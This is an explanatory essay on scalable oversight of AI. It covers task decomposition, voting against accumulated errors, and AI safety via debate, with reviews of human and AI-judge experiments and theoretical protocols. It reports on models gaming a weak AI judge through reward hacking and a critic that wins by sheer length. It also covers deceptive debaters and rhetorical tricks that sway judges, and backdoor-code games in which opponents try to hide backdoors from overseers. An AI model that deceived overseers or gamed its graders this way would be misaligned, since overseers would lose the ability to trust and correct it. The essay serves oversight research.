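The figure for Debate is hardly better than those for the other games, since guessing would give 50%. In Debate and Wargames, however, more capable models made better overseers but no better opponents. In Backdoor Code, the opponents gained more from extra ability, getting better at producing working backdoors but not at hiding them.

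These percentages are extrapolations. The models' ratings spanned only 274 points, so Engels and colleagues extended their fitted lines to reach a gap of 400. In the Backdoor Code games the models actually played, even the strongest opponents did not win significantly more than half the time against the weakest overseers.

A chain of overseers replaces one large gap with several small ones, but every step has to succeed. Suppose that both sides gain equally from general ability, and that the overseer has an advantage of *a* points in the game against an equally capable opponent. If *n* equal steps cover a total gap of *D* points, the chance that they all succeed is

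[1 + 10<sup>(*D*/*n* − *a*)/400</sup>]<sup>−*n*</sup>.

With a gap of 800 points and an advantage of 400, one step succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps raise the chance to 25% and four to 33%, but with eight it falls to 27%. Without the advantage, one step succeeds 1% of the time and two steps do slightly worse. Chaining therefore helps only if the task favors the overseer. Checking a program against a failing input may be such a task, but judging a strategic recommendation probably isn't.

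The percentages in the table assume the best number of steps. Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps, using models they instructed to act as opponents, and calculated the results for chains by treating the steps as independent. In a real chain, a flaw that one overseer misses could make the next overseer worse.

### Questions that resist splitting

Critics of amplification object that some tasks do not divide into parts. Christiano and colleagues reply that the division does not have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model do only 10% better than one, the model can still learn from the difference. The copies can also work in sequence, each using the previous one's results, so the parts do not have to be independent. The trained model may end up treating the question as a whole, because it learns only the final answers. These replies are reasonable, but they depend on the person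 being able to tell which combined answers are better.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) question that assumption. They consider using AI-written research to decide whether a new model is covertly pursuing its own goals. Some parts of that question will still require judgments on which experts disagree, such as how much an experiment on a different model reveals about the new one. Correct parts can also lead to a wrong overall conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the model is safe, but that all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers can be misleading in the same way.

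Bowkis and colleagues still think decomposition is useful whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they say nobody yet knows how often this holds for such research, or how to recombine evidence with shared weaknesses. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) similarly say that researchers need to measure whether good solutions to the parts yield a good solution to the whole.

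In a recent test, splitting helped people describe what they wanted. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, had a model divide the design of a website into small decisions and ask a non-expert about each. The user could pick options, rank them or answer "don't know". With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the finished specification met 55% of the user's requirements, compared with 36% after an ordinary conversation. But Google's coding tool reached 46% without asking any questions, so the conversation was a weak baseline. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method reached 62% and Anthropic's coding tool reached 60%.

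Another model simulated the users in most of these tests, and an AI judge did most of the scoring. The study also provides only indirect evidence about evaluation, because people can know what they want from a website without being able to tell whether a long report is correct.

### Errors that add up

Even if a task divides cleanly, small errors can ruin the result. If a report has 200 parts and raters judge each one correctly 99% of the time, they have only a 13% chance of getting all 200 right. Leike and colleagues consider error accumulation an open question, and suggest using several assistants at once or training some to look for mistakes.

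Voting on each part can greatly reduce errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits a task into single steps and samples answers to each until one answer leads by a fixed number of votes. If a step has two possible answers and each vote is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the first answer to lead by two votes is wrong about once in 9,800 steps. That raises the chance of getting all 200 parts right from 13%, with one vote per part, to 98%. A lead of four votes is enough for a 99% chance of getting a million steps right, because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) confirms that the system completed its million-step task without an observed error.

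But voting corrects only random errors. If a model gets one hard step wrong 60% of the time, requiring a lead of two votes gives the right answer 31% of the time, and requiring a lead of four reduces that to 16%. *LEAD* (2026) reports this kind of failure on the puzzle Checkers Jumping. Voting works well on the Tower of Hanoi, where every step is about equally easy, but on the hard steps of Checkers Jumping the models kept choosing the same wrong move. Combining information from several steps worked better than collecting more votes on a single step.

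## Debate: AI systems arguing before a human judge

Amplification relies on whoever splits the task to think of the right subquestions, such as whether the people in the home-visit trial resembled the town's residents. In a debate, a second AI system has a reason to ask those questions.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a contest between two AI systems:

1. Each debater sees the question and states an answer.
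2. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
4. One debater's win is the other's loss.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters answering the question of where to go on vacation, one with Alaska and the other with Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then has to decide only whether the passport will arrive in time, rather than compare the two destinations as a whole. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through has conceded. The debate therefore follows only one of the many possible lines of argument, with each debater choosing at each turn the point it thinks the other can't defend.

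The same narrowing could in principle settle a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long. One debater names the first false step, and the two argue until they reach an inference the judge can check. The debater can't switch to another step if its objection fails, because it has committed to where the *first* error is. Irving and colleagues expect readers to find this example unsettling, since the judge may not know what most of the words in the final inference mean.

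### One answer key and three kinds of help

Suppose an exam asks what happens to the water level in a small pool when someone in a boat throws a stone overboard and the stone sinks. According to the answer key, the level stays the same. The tested model answers that the level falls. A rater who knows little physics has to decide whether the key is wrong.

In one-sided critique, a single assistant comments on the model's answer. It might write that the answer is wrong because the stone takes up as much room in the boat as on the bottom. Many raters would find this argument convincing and keep the faulty key.

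In consultancy, an AI argues for one answer and the rater can question it. Researchers usually assign the answer at random, so the consultant defends the wrong one half the time. A consultant defending this key could say that objects push water aside according to their size. The rater could expose the mistake by asking whether that also holds for floating objects, but a rater who knew enough to ask that would have little need for a consultant.

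In a debate, the opponent replies that a floating boat pushes aside its own weight in water, including the weight of its load. The debater defending the answer key has to dispute this or lose, so the debate narrows to whether a boat sits lower with a heavy stone in it than with a light ball of the same size. The rater can test this with a plastic bowl in the sink. The boat does sit lower with the stone, so the key is wrong. A three-kilogram stone with a volume of one liter pushes aside three liters of water while it is in the boat, but only one liter once it is on the bottom.

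The opponent protects the rater because it has as much knowledge as the AI that is misleading them and is rewarded for exposing the error. If the opponent doesn't challenge a claim when refuting it would have helped it win, the claim is probably true. Irving and colleagues base their hope for debate on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The assumption fails if the rater prefers the worse argument, or if the opponent misses the error, which is a real risk when both debaters are copies of one model.

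### Early experiments

Language models in 2018 could not hold such a debate, so Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture, argued for different digits, and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge program. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the one arguing for the correct digit won 88.9% of the time.

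The first trials with people found no benefit from debate. They used QuALITY, the set of questions about short stories from the sandwiching experiment. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), people who knew the story wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not help judges who had not read the full text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) added a round of counterarguments, but judges still did about equally well with and without the arguments.

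Longer, interactive debates worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could comment after each round and continue for as long as they liked, though continuing slightly lowered their score. The judges could not read the story, but the debaters could show them short, verified quotations. Most of the human debaters came from New York University's debate team.

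| Who argued | Judges' accuracy after debate | Judges' accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

The 10-point difference for human debaters is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the difference for GPT-4 is not significant. As a consultant, GPT-4 was bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants defending the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues conclude that consultancy gets worse as the AI gets better at arguing, while debate improves. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve as well.

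In 2024, Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on the same kind of hidden-text questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2024 study's human judges benefited substantially from debate, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

Some of debate's lead over consultancy comes from the judge hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares several arrangements with a language model as the judge. On the harder questions, the judge was right 56.7% of the time with one consultant, 62.0% with two consultants who argued separately for opposite answers, and 65.7% with a debate. On the easier questions, the figures were 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%. The debaters' replies to each other added 3.7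 points on the harder questions and 0.3 points on the easier ones.

The judges in the story experiments were at a disadvantage only because they could not read the story. Irving and colleagues had suggested withholding information as a substitute for a gap in skill, because few AI systems at the time were better than people at any suitable task. But a judge who hasn't read a story can still understand any sentence quoted from it, so one good quotation may settle the dispute, whereas a quoted blood test does not settle one for a judge with no medical training. The experiments were too easy in this respect but too hard in another, since real raters can usually look things up. In a 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues let model judges see everything the debaters saw, and debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer the question directly.

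### Human judges in 2026

Carro and colleagues tested debate on ten technical topics, such as quantum computers and images of black holes, with people who lacked knowledge of the subject. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. For one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, people had to decide whether the government banned supersonic passenger flights or funded research into them and gave up. The debater defending the ban pointed out that the Concorde was carrying passengers by 1976.

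After the debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The study had 507 participants, but they were spread over five experiments, and this result comes from 92 of them. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 38 | 53 | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 | 39 | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

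When debate changed people's minds, it mostly moved them toward the correct answer. Consultancy changed more minds, but it moved people away from the correct answer about as often as toward it. It also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without making them more accurate.

This is good evidence that debate corrects mistakes, but it doesn't show that judges become reliable. A judge who answered by coin toss would get at least 53 of 92 right about 9% of the time. The debate group's final lead of about nine points over the consultancy group could also be due to chance.

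Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit transfers to related questions. In a separate experiment, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. However, the two questions may not have been equally hard, and the final score was not significantly above chance (p = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests). The researchers point out that accuracy was nearly the same as in the main experiment, but the margin of error on that comparison runs from −15 to +13 points, so the data are compatible with either full transfer or none.

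Combining judges' votes looks more promising. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and weighted their votes by confidence. These groups were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. In the groups that talked, discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the conversation.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily a debater can win by rhetoric. In the study, 369 people each read a debate about a detective story and named the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim meant to stick in the judge's mind. These tactics moved verdicts an average of 8.6 points towards that side, whether it accused the right suspect or an innocent one. Ordinary rhetoric may have less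 effect, because the study used only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap may reflect the stories rather than the speaking order. There were only four stories, and the honest side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may have been easier.

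### AI judges

The title of Carro and colleagues' paper says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate, which is slightly too broad. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that was not statistically significant, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from debate.

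Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation of when debate helps an AI judge. In their version, a model solves a programming task or a visual puzzle, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges the solution. Neither the solver nor the critic has to defend an assigned answer, and the judge sees the whole problem. They compared this with a form of consultancy in which the solver defends its own solution with no critic.

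The critic raised the judge's macro-F1, which weights "right" and "wrong" verdicts equally, by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize what the critic had written. One of these judges did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Because a better critic and a judge that checked objections occurred together or not at all in the five pairs, the study can't show which matters more.

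Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairs. For AI judges on tasks like these, evaluators can therefore save money by asking for one independent critique instead of a debate. I would not extend that to human raters without testing it, because a person who can't run the program may need the solver's reply to recognize a false objection.

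### Letting the debaters agree

In Disagreement Resolution, two AI consultants that have given different answers cooperate instead of competing (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*). In each round, they look for the crux, the specific premise or step on which they differ. Each may then keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge will nearly always accept an answer they agree on. If they still disagree, the judge decides with the help of the crux.

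On three sets of expert-level questions, including GPQA and *Humanity's Last Exam*, weaker model judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate. Jiang and colleagues' analysis suggests where such a gain comes from. The judge's accuracy is roughly

share of disputes that end in agreement on the right answer + share left unresolved × the judge's accuracy on those.

Suppose 50 of 100 disputes end in agreement on the right answer, 20 end in agreement on the wrong one, and 30 stay open. A judge who can only guess between two answers gets 65 right on average, which is the 50 settled correctly plus half of the 30 still open. In an ordinary debate, all 100 disputes stay open, and the same judge averages 50.

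The extra 15 points come from the consultants, and the judge approves the 20 wrong agreements. Jiang and colleagues show that if the consultants usually agree, the judge's own ability hardly affects the result. They assume the consultants generally reason reliably, and acknowledge that a dishonest model could defeat both this method and debate. The method is therefore a sensible way to resolve honest disagreements, such as disputes between models over an answer key, but a poor safeguard against a deceptive model.

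### Arguments with no visible flaw

Debate also has a theoretical weakness that better judges would not remove. Irving and colleagues' mathematical case for it assumes perfect debaters, which would need unlimited computing power that no AI system has. Their argument treats the judge as a computer that can check only small steps. Working alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class called P, which have a reasonably fast solution. With one AI supplying evidence, it can also confirm answers that have a short, checkable proof (the class NP). With two perfect debaters, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long they take. An example is working out who wins a long board game with perfect play.

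Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. If she is wrong, it has a prime factor of at most 300 digits. She splits the candidates into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob has run a standard test that proves the number is not prime but doesn't reveal a factor. He knows that at least one of Alice's two claims is false, but neither he nor Alice knows which. If they keep halving the range he picks, he would have to guess a false claim about a thousand times in a row to expose the error.

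This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020. Bob could avoid losing here by showing the judge his test, but a long argument about economics may have no such shortcut. He could then say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a debater attacking a sound argument would also say. The judge must either require a specific flaw, which lets long bad arguments win, or accept the general objection, which makes long good arguments lose.

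Theorists have proposed protocols that restrict the kinds of argument a debater may use. Elasky and colleagues describe one from 2023, doubly-efficient debate, as letting an honest debater with ordinary computing power win even against an opponent with vastly more. The guarantee applies only to problems where, roughly, the honest debater can work through the whole argument step by step. This excludes many of the problems for which debate seemed most promising.

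Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, applies more widely. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to name the false one. The argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims can't overturn the conclusion. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the debaters may still be dishonest on a few. They also note that Bob's winning strategy can depend in complicated ways on how Alice lies.

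Li and colleagues' own protocol, from October 2026, handles the same stable arguments but gives a guarantee for each individual question. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a statistical method, and that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing which are false, and his chance of hitting a false one is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%. If Alice had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single false claim could overturn her majority, and Bob's chance might be just 2%. The protocol therefore lets Bob win outright by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

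Deciding whether a particular paper supports the method may require a separate debate. If Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of succeeding at each of three levels, a single run exposes a lie with a probability of at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64. About 190 runs would raise that to 95%. With 99 sub-claims at every level, checking everything would take 99³, or about 970,000, judgments. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on such problems if it learns about human judgment only from people's answers.

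For this to work, the debaters must agree beforehand on how the sub-claims combine into a conclusion, and Alice needs a stable argument for whatever is true. Some true claims may have only fragile arguments, such as a long proof in which every step is essential. The theory also assumes that the person judges the last small claim correctly. Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests that this assumption may not hold when a skilled debater is trying to influence the verdict.

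### Debate in evaluation

Evaluators have mostly used only parts of debate. In the medical benchmark audit, a second AI reviewer had to defend the published key against the first, and Critique-Resilient Benchmarking lets two models argue over a critique before anyone rules on it. Elasky and colleagues found by accident that debates can also expose faulty tests. Their debaters' arguments revealed mismatches between the instructions and the tests in BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and the researchers used these findings to build a corrected version.

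A critic can also make it harder for a model to fool the AI that grades it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. In early runs without a word limit, however, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer. This limit also left the critic less room to explain a complicated error.

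None of these studies tests debate on the work where evaluators most need help. The human judges chose between two short answers, and the researchers knew which was right. No specialists used debate to grade research proofs or long reports, and the debaters in the 2026 human experiments had not trained against human judges, so they had little chance to discover which tricks work. A benchmark audit would be a good first test. The organizers could randomly assign disputed answer keys to experts who work unaided, see a single critique, or see a full debate, and compare their verdicts with those of a slower panel that solves each question from scratch.
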